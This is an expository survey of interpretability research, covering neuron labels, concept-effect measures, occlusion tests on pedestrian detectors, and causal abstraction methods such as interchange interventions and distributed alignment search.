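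### Written descriptions of language-model neurons

The evidence that single neurons stand for things people have names for is weaker in language models. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Only about 1,700 descriptions scored 0.8 or more.

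Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these best-described neurons. They wrote new sentences containing words that fitted each description, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. The neurons were active for 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and 50% of the words that activated them fitted the descriptions. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

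Such descriptions could score so well because the original scores used only ten text samples per neuron, five of which contained its strongest activations. For example, if a description covers the years 2000 and 2001 but the neuron responds only to 2000, the mistake would seldom show up because random samples rarely mention 2001.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour as their descriptions imply. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with the right year. If some neurons represent the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions did no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations correlated with the concept did much better, and in the first layer the top 20% of them, still hundreds of neurons, accounted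 for 80% of the effect. They found no task on which replacing one neuron's value changed the model's behaviour as that neuron's description implied.

Better descriptions might improve the accuracy figures, but they would not explain why no single neuron carried a concept's effect. The tests covered only a few concepts, such as numbers, places and verb tenses, and Huang and colleagues accept that a neuron might pass the test on a task they didn't try. On this evidence, the 2018 premise fits GPT-2 XL much better than it fits the last convolutional layer of AlexNet.

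### Can people tell what a neuron responds to?

A written label may be a poor test of whether people understand a neuron, since they may grasp a visual pattern that has no convenient name. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, therefore asked people to predict activations. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then had to say which of two new photographs would activate it more. The experiment collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine image models.

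People were right about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs, compared with 50% by guessing. Synthetic images helped less. Larger and more accurate models were no easier to read, and none was easier than GoogLeNet, the 2014 network also known as InceptionV1.

The 80% is less impressive than it looks, partly because one of the two new photographs was among the most activating in the collection and the other among the least. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) makes the same criticism of an earlier version of the test, calling it easier than predicting activations for randomly chosen images. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance "breaks down dramatically" when the choice gets harder. A person can also pass the test on a polysemantic neuron by recognising just one of the things it responds to.

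Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test on two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should have scored about 50%, by chance. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, probably because the least activating images allowed them to rule out one of the photographs. ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the original results, 83% to 80%, but its gain over the new baseline is smaller, at 23 points against 27. Colin and colleagues did not use neurons in their own comparison of models, on the grounds that neurons are so often polysemantic.

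### Compound descriptions and absent concepts

Compositional descriptions use logical formulas such as "(cat AND white) OR dog" to describe a neuron that responds to several things. A search algorithm looks for the formula that best overlaps with the neuron's activations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets users name any concepts they want instead of relying on a fixed list of labelled ones. A segmentation model, which marks out objects in pictures, then finds those concepts. This partly answers Räz's complaint about the list, although somebody still has to think of the right concept.

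La Rosa and Gilpin described weak activations as well as strong ones by dividing each neuron's activations into five ranges. They tested 512 neurons in a scene classifier, using concepts from the labels of an existing picture collection. Formulas of up to three concepts had an average overlap score of 0.21 in the lowest range and 0.08 in the highest. The lowest range probably covers more of each picture, making a high score easier to get. But in the highest range, where a neuron's meaning should be clearest, only 21% of the activations fell inside the regions that the formula described. So even a formula of three concepts leaves most of a typical neuron's activity unexplained.

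The formulas can also contain NOT, which records that the neuron's active regions rarely overlap with the concept that follows it. A neuron described as "NOT boats" isn't necessarily suppressed by boats. Hesse and colleagues tested for suppression by pasting a small patch into a corner of the pictures that most activated each unit. In ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random one. Patches chosen because they activated the unit least lowered it to 0.03, which shows that many units do respond to the absence of particular patterns. But patches showing the concept after NOT in a compositional description had no more effect than random patches.

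The suppressing patterns often came from similar classes. One unit important for recognising Border collies was suppressed by patterns typical of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. A description based only on the pictures that activate this unit would omit Leonbergers, so a user relying on it would not expect a Leonberger in the background to lower the network's confidence in the collie.

Attempts to correct a network can also fail if they overlook what it infers from a feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin-lesion classifier on pictures where every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant one did. When they put the patches on the malignant lesions instead, the classifier got every malignant case wrong. Training it not to use the patch as evidence of a benign lesion raised its accuracy on those cases only to 17%, because it still used the lack of a patch as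 evidence of malignancy. Penalising the use of either cue raised the accuracy to 43%.

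## How can the effect of a head on a detection be measured?

Some image classifiers have units that match heads, but a good match doesn't measure how much a head contributes to a detection. An engineer can measure that by removing the head from the photograph and running the network again, or by finding something inside the network that represents the head and changing it.

### Removing a concept from the picture

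Simply comparing pictures that contain a concept with pictures that don't can mislead. Suppose that cars and bicycles usually appear together in a collection of street photographs. A network that recognises bicycles will then give higher scores, on average, to pictures with cars, even if erasing the cars would change nothing. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, use this example to motivate a measure that they call the causal concept effect. For a concept C and a classifier f, it is

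CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is the picture, f(I) is the classifier's output and E is an average over pictures. The first term is the average output if we made every picture contain the concept. The second is the average output if we made every picture lack it, leaving everything else alone. Without the two do's, the formula is just the ordinary comparison between pictures that happen to contain the concept and pictures that don't. In the two-neuron detector, if heads and legs always appeared together, that comparison would give 3 for the head, whose effect is really 2.

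Goyal and colleagues show the difference with a network that classifies bars as horizontal or vertical. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, so the network could have relied on colour, but it learned to use orientation instead. Changing a bar's colour did not change the network's answer, and the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an earlier method that matches concepts to directions in a layer's activations, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

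The definition treats a picture as caused by what is in the scene. A process that Goyal and colleagues call g turns a list of concepts into pixels, and the size of a concept's effect on the detection depends on g. An engineer could hide a pedestrian's head behind a road sign, blur it, or paint over it with the street behind, and each edit might give a different effect size. Choosing an edit, like choosing between zero and the average in ablation, is partly a choice about which question to ask.

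The definition also assumes that we can change one concept without changing the others, but removing a head also removes the face and any hat. The average covers every picture in the collection, so taken literally it includes the effect of adding heads to empty streets. Someone who wants to know why a network detected a particular pedestrian needs only to compare the original photograph with a copy without the head.

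### Black patches and painted-in backgrounds

The simplest way to remove a head is to cover it with a black rectangle, but the network may respond to the rectangle itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They blacked out small squares of ordinary photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. As they blacked out more squares, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". This happened even when they covered the least relevant squares first, and by the time a quarter of the picture was black, most predictions had little to do with what remained visible.

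The bias also affects explanations. LIME, a popular method, scores the regions of a picture by covering them in many combinations and observing the output. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different cover colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed barely more than random rankings would.

Jain and colleagues found two remedies. A vision transformer processes a picture as a set of separate patches, so an engineer can leave out the patches that contain the head instead of painting over them. When they did this, the network usually kept its original answer even with large parts of the picture left out. A convolutional network needs a complete picture, but training ResNet-50 on pictures with half the squares missing made it less sensitive to black squares. Retraining produces a different network, though, and the engineer may have wanted to know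 about the original.

Blacking out patches instead of dropping them can bias a transformer's answer too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan on which a vision transformer correctly reported a tumour, but reported a healthy brain when irrelevant regions were masked and the tumour was still visible. They leave the network unchanged and adjust its output scores z with a learned formula, Wz + b, fitted so that the answer for a masked picture matches the answer for the whole one. This takes little computation and works on networks whose insides are inaccessible. But because the correction is trained to make masking change the answer as little as possible, it may hide the effect an engineer is trying to measure by removing a head.

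An image generator can also fill the gap with something plausible, which is called inpainting. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes this way to compare how much they matter to people's descriptions and to those of AI models. The paper notes two risks. The generator fills the hole with whatever its training makes likely, so part of the change in the output may come from what it adds rather than from the object's removal, and it may also alter the picture outside the hole. As a check, the researchers repeated the edits with a second generator of a very different design and got the same main findings. Heads probably need more care than most objects, because a generator trained on few images of people without heads may well paint in another head.

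### Hiding parts of pedestrians

Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022) come closest to measuring directly how a pedestrian's head affects detection, in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*. They trained a small version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, on street photographs taken from a car. They then pasted a cardboard box over the upper half of each pedestrian, as if the person were carrying it, or a brick wall over the lower half. For comparison, they trained one network to find only the upper halves of pedestrians and another to find only the lower halves. The table gives each network's mean average precision for pedestrians, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed and false detections.

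| Network trained to find | Original photographs | Box over upper half | Wall over lower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bodies | 0.874 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| Upper halves | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.823 |
| Lower halves | 0.845 | 0.787 | 0.638 |

The whole-body network's average confidence fell by about 0.13 with the box and 0.04 with the wall. If a fall of more than 0.5 counts as a lost detection, the network lost 8.3% of its detections with the box and 1.0% with the wall. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the upper half of the body is considerably more important for detection.

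The lower-half network's results are a reason for some caution about the size of the effect. The box did not cover any legs, yet that network's score fell by 0.058, compared with 0.083 for the whole-body network. Some of the drop may therefore come from the presence of a strange object rather than the loss of the head and shoulders, although the lower-half network may also have been using the upper body as a cue. In one photograph, the whole-body network found a pedestrian only after the researchers added the box. The box also hid half the body, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the head from that of the shoulders and arms.

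*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, suggests the opposite. It tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. People had already marked 17 points on each body and recorded whether each point was visible. On average, the detectors' miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a point on the lower body was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 percentage points for the upper body and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose.

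These gaps are associations, because nobody hid body parts to test the effect. A pedestrian whose ankles are out of sight is often standing behind a parked car, which may hide the knees and hips as well. The 4.7-point gap for the head is even harder to interpret, and it is not an estimate of what would happen if the head disappeared. It is based on the nose, which counts as hidden when a person faces away from the camera, even though the head is still in full view. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also found that detectors miss fewer people seen from behind than from the front, which probably makes the gap for noses smaller.

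Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) studied the head as a whole in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*. Their dataset has 820 pedestrians, some partly hidden in the original image and others covered by pasted-in objects, with an estimate of how much of each body is hidden. They compared how three detectors performed on the 568 pedestrians whose heads were visible and the 252 whose heads were not. In both groups, performance declined as more of the body was hidden, and they concluded that the detectors are not biased towards visible heads.

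Heads could still matter a good deal even if that conclusion is right. If two pedestrians are both 40% hidden and only one has a visible head, the other must be showing more of something else, so the comparison tests whether a head matters more than an equal area of torso or leg. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (2022) assigns 9% of the body's surface to the head, 36% to the torso and 18% to each leg. A detector that gave equal weight to all visible body area would do worse with the head hidden, but not as badly as with the legs hidden.

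None of these studies measured the effect of removing only the head. An engineer with an image editor could do it in an afternoon without knowing anything about neurons. The 2018 argument about users who can intervene only on neurons therefore applies to few users.

An edit does not show how the effect passes through the network, though. Suppose painting out the head lowers the probability of "pedestrian" by 0.3. In one network, the probability might fall because a head detector became less active, and in another because the person's outline no longer had the right shape. The two networks would probably react differently to someone under an umbrella. The engineer has to look inside the networks to tell them apart without photographing every case.

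### The 2018 method

Harradon and colleagues trained three or four autoencoders on the activations of an image classifier, spacing them evenly through its convolutional layers. An autoencoder is a network trained to turn its input into a code and then rebuild the input from that code. Here the code consists of feature images, which are maps of where in the picture each feature is active. Each feature image is a candidate for a concept variable. The researchers hoped that training would produce features that people could recognise.

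Write a for the activations at some depth, c for the encoder, d for the decoder, and r for the rest of the network, which turns activations into output probabilities. Training makes three quantities, called losses, as small as possible. Two of them concern how well the code preserves the activations:

L_shallow = |d(c(a)) − a|₁
L_deep = KL(r(a) ‖ r(d(c(a))))

The shallow loss adds up the absolute differences between the rebuilt activations and the originals. The deep loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the network's output probabilities before and after the rebuilt activations replace the originals. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Harradon and colleagues gave the deep loss far more weight, so the decoder could rebuild the activations loosely as long as the network's output stayed the same.

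The third quantity, the interpretability loss, favours codes in which few features are active, each feature covers smooth patches of the picture, and different features are independent of one another. These are mathematical stand-ins for being understandable, and nothing in them refers to heads or feet. The total is a weighted sum:

L = λ_shallow L_shallow + λ_deep L_deep + λ_interpretability L_interpretability

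To choose the three weights, the researchers changed them by factors of ten until the output looked reasonable, which took one or two rounds for each collection of pictures.

The autoencoders also offered a way to avoid the impossible combinations of activations that can result from overwriting neurons directly. If an experimenter changes the code instead, the decoder should turn it into activations with the usual correlations between them. Harradon and colleagues do not report testing this, and a code with one feature missing may be unlike any code the decoder was trained on.

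To collect data, they ran pictures through the network and set each feature image to zero independently with probability 0.1. This works like random assignment in a drug trial, because chance alone decides which features are set to zero, so nothing else about the picture can account for the differences that follow. They dropped features that were almost always zero, averaged each remaining feature image into one number, and sorted those numbers into two bins, roughly "low" and "high". They found that two bins were enough to fit the data as well as possible.

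They then fitted a Bayesian network, a causal model in which each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The variables at each depth depend only on those at the previous depth, except the shallowest, which depend on the picture's label. The original network is deterministic, but this summary has to be probabilistic because many different activations fall into the same bin. Averaging also discards position, so a head on a pair of shoulders and a head lying on the ground could give the same value.

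### The expected causal effect

Harradon and colleagues define the effect of setting a variable Xᵢ to the value xᵢ on an outcome xⱼ, given some evidence Z, as

Effect(xᵢ → xⱼ, Z) = P(xⱼ | do(xᵢ), Z′) − P(xⱼ | Z′)

where Z′ is the part of the evidence that does not lie downstream of Xᵢ. The expected causal effect is the average over the values of Xᵢ, weighted by how probable each value is given all the evidence:

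Expected effect = Σ P(Xᵢ = xᵢ | Z) × Effect(xᵢ → xⱼ, Z)

This measure compares an intervention with no intervention, whereas the causal concept effect compares the presence of a concept with its absence. The two can differ greatly. In an invented example, a feature is high in 60% of pictures, and the chance of a detection is 90% when the feature is forced high and 50% when it is forced low. If nothing else influences both the feature and the output, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Forcing the feature high therefore adds 0.16 and forcing it low subtracts 0.24, while the difference between high and low is 0.40.

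Suppose the evidence is a detected pedestrian. The chance that the feature was high rises to 0.54/0.74, or about 73%, and the expected effect is 0.73 × 0.16 − 0.27 × 0.24, or about 0.05, even though the effects of the feature's presence and absence differ by 0.40. With no evidence, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the expected effect would be zero. The measure may still be useful for ranking features, but an expected effect of 0.175 does not mean that removing the feature lowers the chance of a detection by 17.5 points.

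### Outlines, feet and a missing head

Harradon and colleagues report expected effects for VGG16, an image classifier, on the Inria collection of pedestrian photographs. Their list has 14 features, of which these are four:

| Feature | Name given to it | Expected causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4, feature 6 | none | 0.175 |
| Level 3, feature 3 | a person's outline | 0.097 |
| Level 2, feature 10 | none | 0.057 |
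| Level 3, feature 28 | feet | 0.0007 |

(Level 0 is the shallowest. The levels in the list run from 0 to 4, which makes five, although the text mentions three or four autoencoders.)

On the photograph that the paper shows, the outline feature had the largest effect, 0.13. The feet feature came last of the 14, and Harradon and colleagues suggest that the visibility of feet may not matter much to the classifier. The feature with the largest effect overall has no name, and a user who learns that feature 6 at level 4 caused a detection is hardly better off than one who learns that a neuron did.

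The paper does not report how much a head contributes to detecting a pedestrian, the question that motivated its method. It shows a feature that picks out heads, but that feature comes from a different network, VGG19, trained to identify bird species, and the paper does not report the feature's effect either.

The evidence for the names is also weak. Harradon and colleagues displayed each feature image next to those of the most similar pictures in the collection, and a person decided what they had in common. As when a neuron is named from the pictures that activate it most, the name could be wrong. The "feet" feature might respond to any dark shape near the pavement. The feature's tiny effect is also weak evidence that feet don't matter, because other features may carry information about feet, just as several units in VGG-16 matched heads.

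A feature named after one part of the body can carry information about other parts too. *SapiensID* (2025), on a network that recognises people, describes masking internal features for body parts from the nose to the ankles. The results reflected each part plus some of its surroundings, because earlier layers had mixed information from all over the picture. The paper suggests that covering the part in the picture would give a more accurate measurement. Doing this would also help check the 2018 features. If the "feet" feature stays high when the feet are painted out, its name is wrong. If the feature drops, but the pedestrian probability drops by much more than expected from zeroing the feature, the feet also affect the detection through some other route.

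### Checking estimates against known effects

Harradon and colleagues had no independent figure to check their estimated effects against. Later researchers have built test cases in which they can work out the correct effect by direct intervention.

Goyal and colleagues did this for image generators, using a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that produces a picture from a list of labels and some random numbers. They changed one label and kept everything else the same, which gave a pair of pictures that should differ only in that concept. The average difference in the classifier's output over many pairs estimates the concept's effect. To edit a real photograph, they first inferred the random numbers that would reproduce it and then switched the label.

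They tested both versions on the coloured bars and on photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object, such as a dog, pasted in. In both sets of images, they could change the concept directly and so compute the true effect. They varied how strongly the concept correlated with one of the two classes in the training pictures.

| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Estimate from edited photographs | Comparison without intervention |
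|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar colour | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bar colour | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

(For the bars, the "edited photographs" are test images.)

The generated pairs came close to the true effect every time, while the comparison without intervention always overestimated it. Editing existing pictures gave only about half the true effect when the correlation was strong, which is a problem for an engineer with a question about one photograph. It did better on coloured digits, where a typical estimate was 0.099 against a true value of 0.094. The pasted object always had the same size and position, so these edits were easier than removing pedestrians' heads.

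Goyal and colleagues propose two sanity checks for cases where the true effect is unknown. Changing the label itself, such as turning a 3 into a 7, should have a large estimated effect, and changing a random dummy concept should have an estimated effect close to zero. On the coloured digits, the estimate was 0.152 for the label, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy concept. Failing either check strongly suggests that the estimate is wrong, but an estimate can pass both and still be wrong.

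In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) trained networks on 50,000 rendered pictures of cartoon birds, some with one or more parts missing. Each of the 50 species had its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the right answer for an incomplete bird was every species that its remaining parts allowed. Because the networks had already seen birds without beaks, removing a beak lowered the score only if the beak was informative. They used these drops in score to grade 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. They note that this treats each part as if the network processed it separately, which need not be true. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one at a time will make both look unimportant.

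The effects in these tests are effects on the output. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, check estimates for the layers inside a network as well. Their method starts from pictures that people have labelled with a list of concepts. It looks for the weighted combination of concepts that varies most closely with some weighted combination of a layer's activations, subtracts what that pair explains, and repeats. It then divides the explained variation among the individual concepts. Where two concepts overlap, the one that contributes more strongly gets the shared part. The result for each layer is a set of shares that add up to one:

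share of concept 1 + … + share of concept q + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1

The outcome here is what the network has to predict. The user can take the unexplained share as a warning that the list of concepts may be incomplete, or that the layer may represent some of them in a way that weighted sums can't capture.

Rane and colleagues obtained correct answers from a simulator that draws simple brain-like pictures from a known causal model. They intervened on the model's variables and measured how much of each layer's variation each concept caused. Only 15 of 100 concepts affected the networks. They then scored ICON and seven other methods against these answers, from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for complete disagreement. In the last layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22 and the best rival's was 0.39. At the output itself, partial R², a standard statistical measure,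 did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

They also added a fake microscope lens to photographs of skin cancer. Across networks trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures, the lens's share at the output rose from about zero to 43%. The method also shows where a network filters out a concept. Even in a network trained without the lens, early layers registered it in the test pictures, but the network filtered it out a few layers before the output. A network trained with the lens in 40% of the melanoma pictures carried it through to the output.

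Rane and colleagues call ICON observational, meaning that it makes no interventions, and recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests. For example, ICON attributed the output of a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans mainly to the person's sex. The network was right 60.0% of the time, but when Rane and colleagues retrained it on people among whom sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

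Body parts would be a hard case for ICON. Heads, shoulders and legs nearly always appear together in photographs of pedestrians, so most of the variation they explain would be shared, and ICON would assign the shared variation to whichever part contributed most. A head that the network used could end up with a share near zero. Photographs in which the parts vary separately would reduce the problem, but getting enough of them requires editing the heads out.

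## When is a higher-level model true to the network?

Estimating what a head contributes to a detection requires a model with a variable for heads. Such a model can give the network's score correctly for every photograph and still be wrong about how the network computes it. Before trusting the model's estimates about heads, an engineer has to know that the model matches the network's internal computation as well as its output.

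### The two conditions of 2018

Harradon and colleagues set two formal conditions on a concept-level model. Write I for the network's inputs, O for its outputs, R for all its neurons, and C for the concept variables that replace the neurons. The conditions are

∫ P(O, I, R) dR = ∫ P(O, I, C) dC
P(O, I | R, do(i′)) = P(O, I | C, do(i′))

Integrating over the neurons or the concepts removes them from the formula and leaves only how often each input occurs with each output. The first condition requires these frequencies to be the same in both models. The second requires both models to respond in the same way when someone changes the input, for example by painting out a head.

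Both conditions compare only inputs and outputs. To see what they miss, consider a second small detector, which gives every picture the same score as the two-neuron detector but computes it differently:

r₁ = H
r₂ = 2H + L
y = r₂

The first neuron, r₁, detects heads, but the score doesn't depend on it. Suppose an engineer reads a head variable from r₁ and a legs variable from r₂ − 2r₁, and proposes the model y = 2 × head + legs. This model meets both conditions because it gives the right score for all four pictures. Under this model, switching off the head variable in a picture with a head and legs lowers the score from 3 to 1. But if the engineer zeroes r₁, the network's only head neuron, the score stays at 3.

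Harradon and colleagues wanted users to be able to intervene on concepts "without compromising the true causal semantics of the network". Their two conditions don't guarantee this, because neither requires an intervention on a concept to have the same effect as some intervention on the neurons. Their three further criteria, that concepts should be few, interpretable and sufficient for the network's task, don't guarantee it either. Their experiments were stricter than their definition, since they estimated the effects by setting features inside the network to zero.

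### Matching the interventions

The theory of causal abstraction adds the missing requirement. It compares a low-level model, here the network N, with a high-level model H by means of two maps. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the high-level model. The other, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. For every intervention i that ω covers, Geiger and colleagues require that

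τ(result of running N under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

There are two ways to work out what an intervention does. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the final state, or we can translate the intervention and run the high-level model. The high-level model is true to the network, for the interventions covered, if both methods always give the same high-level state. Every high-level state must correspond to some network state, but τ may leave some network states untranslated, such as one that amounts to half a head and minus half a pair of legs.

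This equation on its own allows some strange maps. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each high-level variable its own set of neurons and a rule for computing its value from theirs. No neuron may belong to two sets, though some may belong to none. Geiger and colleagues show that building a high-level model this way is always equivalent to dropping some neurons, merging the rest into groups, and treating some of each group's values as the same.

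Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and then checks whether the two results agree. With each object coded as 0 or 1, the network has two neurons for the first pair:

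h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both neurons are 0 if the objects match, and one is 1 and the other 0 if they differ. You need both neurons to tell whether the pair matches, because it matches exactly when h₁ = h₂. The variable "first pair matches" therefore corresponds to these two neurons, and the variable for the second pair corresponds to another two. Intervening on either set then changes the network's answer in the same way as it would change the algorithm's.

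### A change of coordinates

The original pedestrian detector, with r₁ = H + L and r₂ = H − L, can't be divided up this way. Reading off either the head or the legs takes both neurons, but no neuron may belong to two sets.

We can avoid this problem by using the translation from neurons to body parts as new coordinates for the layer, with head = (r₁ + r₂)/2 and legs = (r₁ − r₂)/2. Each high-level variable then has its own coordinate, and the model y = 2 × head + legs passes the constructive test, because switching off either coordinate changes the score as the model predicts.

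However, intervening on a coordinate differs slightly from intervening on a neuron. Setting the head to 0 makes r₁ equal to legs and r₂ equal to −legs. These values differ from picture to picture, so no single pair of constants removes the head in every picture. Geiger and colleagues therefore extended the theory to operations that replace a variable's rule with another rule instead of a constant.

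### Interchange interventions

In a real network, the experimenter doesn't know in advance which activations mean "no head", so an interchange intervention takes them from a second input. The experimenter runs the network on this source input, copies part of its activations into a run on a base input, and lets that run finish. The experimenter then makes the matching substitution in the high-level model and checks whether its output matches the network's.

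*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, carrying a one when the ones digits add up to ten or more. The base input is 17 + 25, and the value of the carry comes from 30 + 47.

| | Base: 17 + 25 | Source: 30 + 47 | Base with the source's carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones digit of the answer | 2 | 7 | 2 |
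| Carry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens digit of the answer | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |
| Answer | 42 | 77 | 32 |

The high-level model predicts 32, which is the wrong answer to both sums. This makes it a good test, because a network that adds correctly is unlikely to output 32 unless the copied activations hold the carry and nothing else. If the network still answers 42, the copied activations don't affect the carry, and if it answers 77, the experimenter has copied too much. Mueller and colleagues found at best faint signs of a carry variable in the two language models they tested, so those models don't reliably answer 32.

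Copied activations have an advantage over zeros and averages because the network actually produces them for some input, and we can infer from that input what they should mean. However, the combination of copied and original activations may be one that no input produces.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that the high-level model passes. For a collection D of pairs, each with a base b and a source s, it is

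IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N's output on b with the copied part from s = H's output on b with the matching variable from s]

where 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is simply the rate at which the two models agree without any intervention.

The result depends on the choice of pairs. When Mueller and colleagues draw their sums at random, the source's carry changes the high-level model's answer only about half the time. Copying activations that have no effect would then score about 50% on a network that adds correctly. Mueller and colleagues use random pairs for only half of their addition tests. In the other half, the new carry always changes the high-level model's answer.

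### Distributed alignment search

We could find the right coordinates for the two-neuron detector with a little algebra, but a layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method called distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds coordinates by training. The researcher proposes a high-level model, then chooses a variable in it, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions k. The search starts with k random directions at right angles to one another, each of length 1, which form the rows of a matrix R. If the layer's activations are a_b for the base and a_s for the source, the intervention is

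a_new = a_b + Rᵀ(R a_s − R a_b)

This intervention measures both sets of activations along the k directions and moves the base by the difference, leaving its components at right angles to those directions unchanged. The network then finishes its run, and training adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to bring the output closer to the high-level model's prediction. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, the method also sets aside some dimensions for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

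In the two-neuron detector, the head's direction is R = (1, 1)/√2. The base is a complete pedestrian, with neurons at (2, 0), and the source is legs alone, with neurons at (1, −1). The base's component along R is √2 and the source's is 0. The intervention therefore adds −√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, −1) to the base, which puts the neurons at (1, −1). The score falls to 1, as the high-level model predicts.

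The first version of DAS needed a manual search for the right number of dimensions, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the number during training. The original experiments found perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's, as "poodle" implies "dog"). Unlike the equality variable, the entailment variable could be broken down into parts that stood for the individual words. An alignment can therefore be perfect even if the network stores something more detailed than the variable in the high-level model.

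An imperfect score is harder to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an accuracy of 70% means that a high-level model is mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and used DAS to look for partial sums. Up to layer 4 they could find each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers first did better than hypotheses with other orders, but was only partly accurate.

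One trivial model had perfect accuracy at every layer. Its only internal variable is the total of all three numbers, so it shows only that the network somehow computes the answer. Because such an uninformative model can score well, Pîslar and colleagues also measure a model's strength, the share of inputs for which it specifies intermediate steps. They assign different inputs to different high-level models, and leave the rest to the trivial one. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, one combination covered 88% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while the models it combined each covered less than half when used alone. However, a greedy search assigns inputs to models, so the inputs in a group may have nothing in common that a person could state.

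### Can any algorithm fit any network?

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible change of coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, leaving these maps unrestricted makes any algorithm for a task count as an abstraction of any network that performs the task, so the test cannot distinguish between such algorithms. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital pictures are. It also assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input and has, for every possible output, some state that leads to it. Finally, the network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting these assumptions, though they acknowledge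 exceptions.

The addition example roughly shows why this works. If a layer preserves all the information about the input, its activations identify the input as 17 + 25. A sufficiently complicated map can label those activations "carry = 1" whether or not the network computes a carry. After the interchange, the map has to turn "17 + 25 with carry 0" back into activations, and any activations that make the later layers output 32 will do. The higher-level model then passes the test perfectly because the map does the arithmetic.

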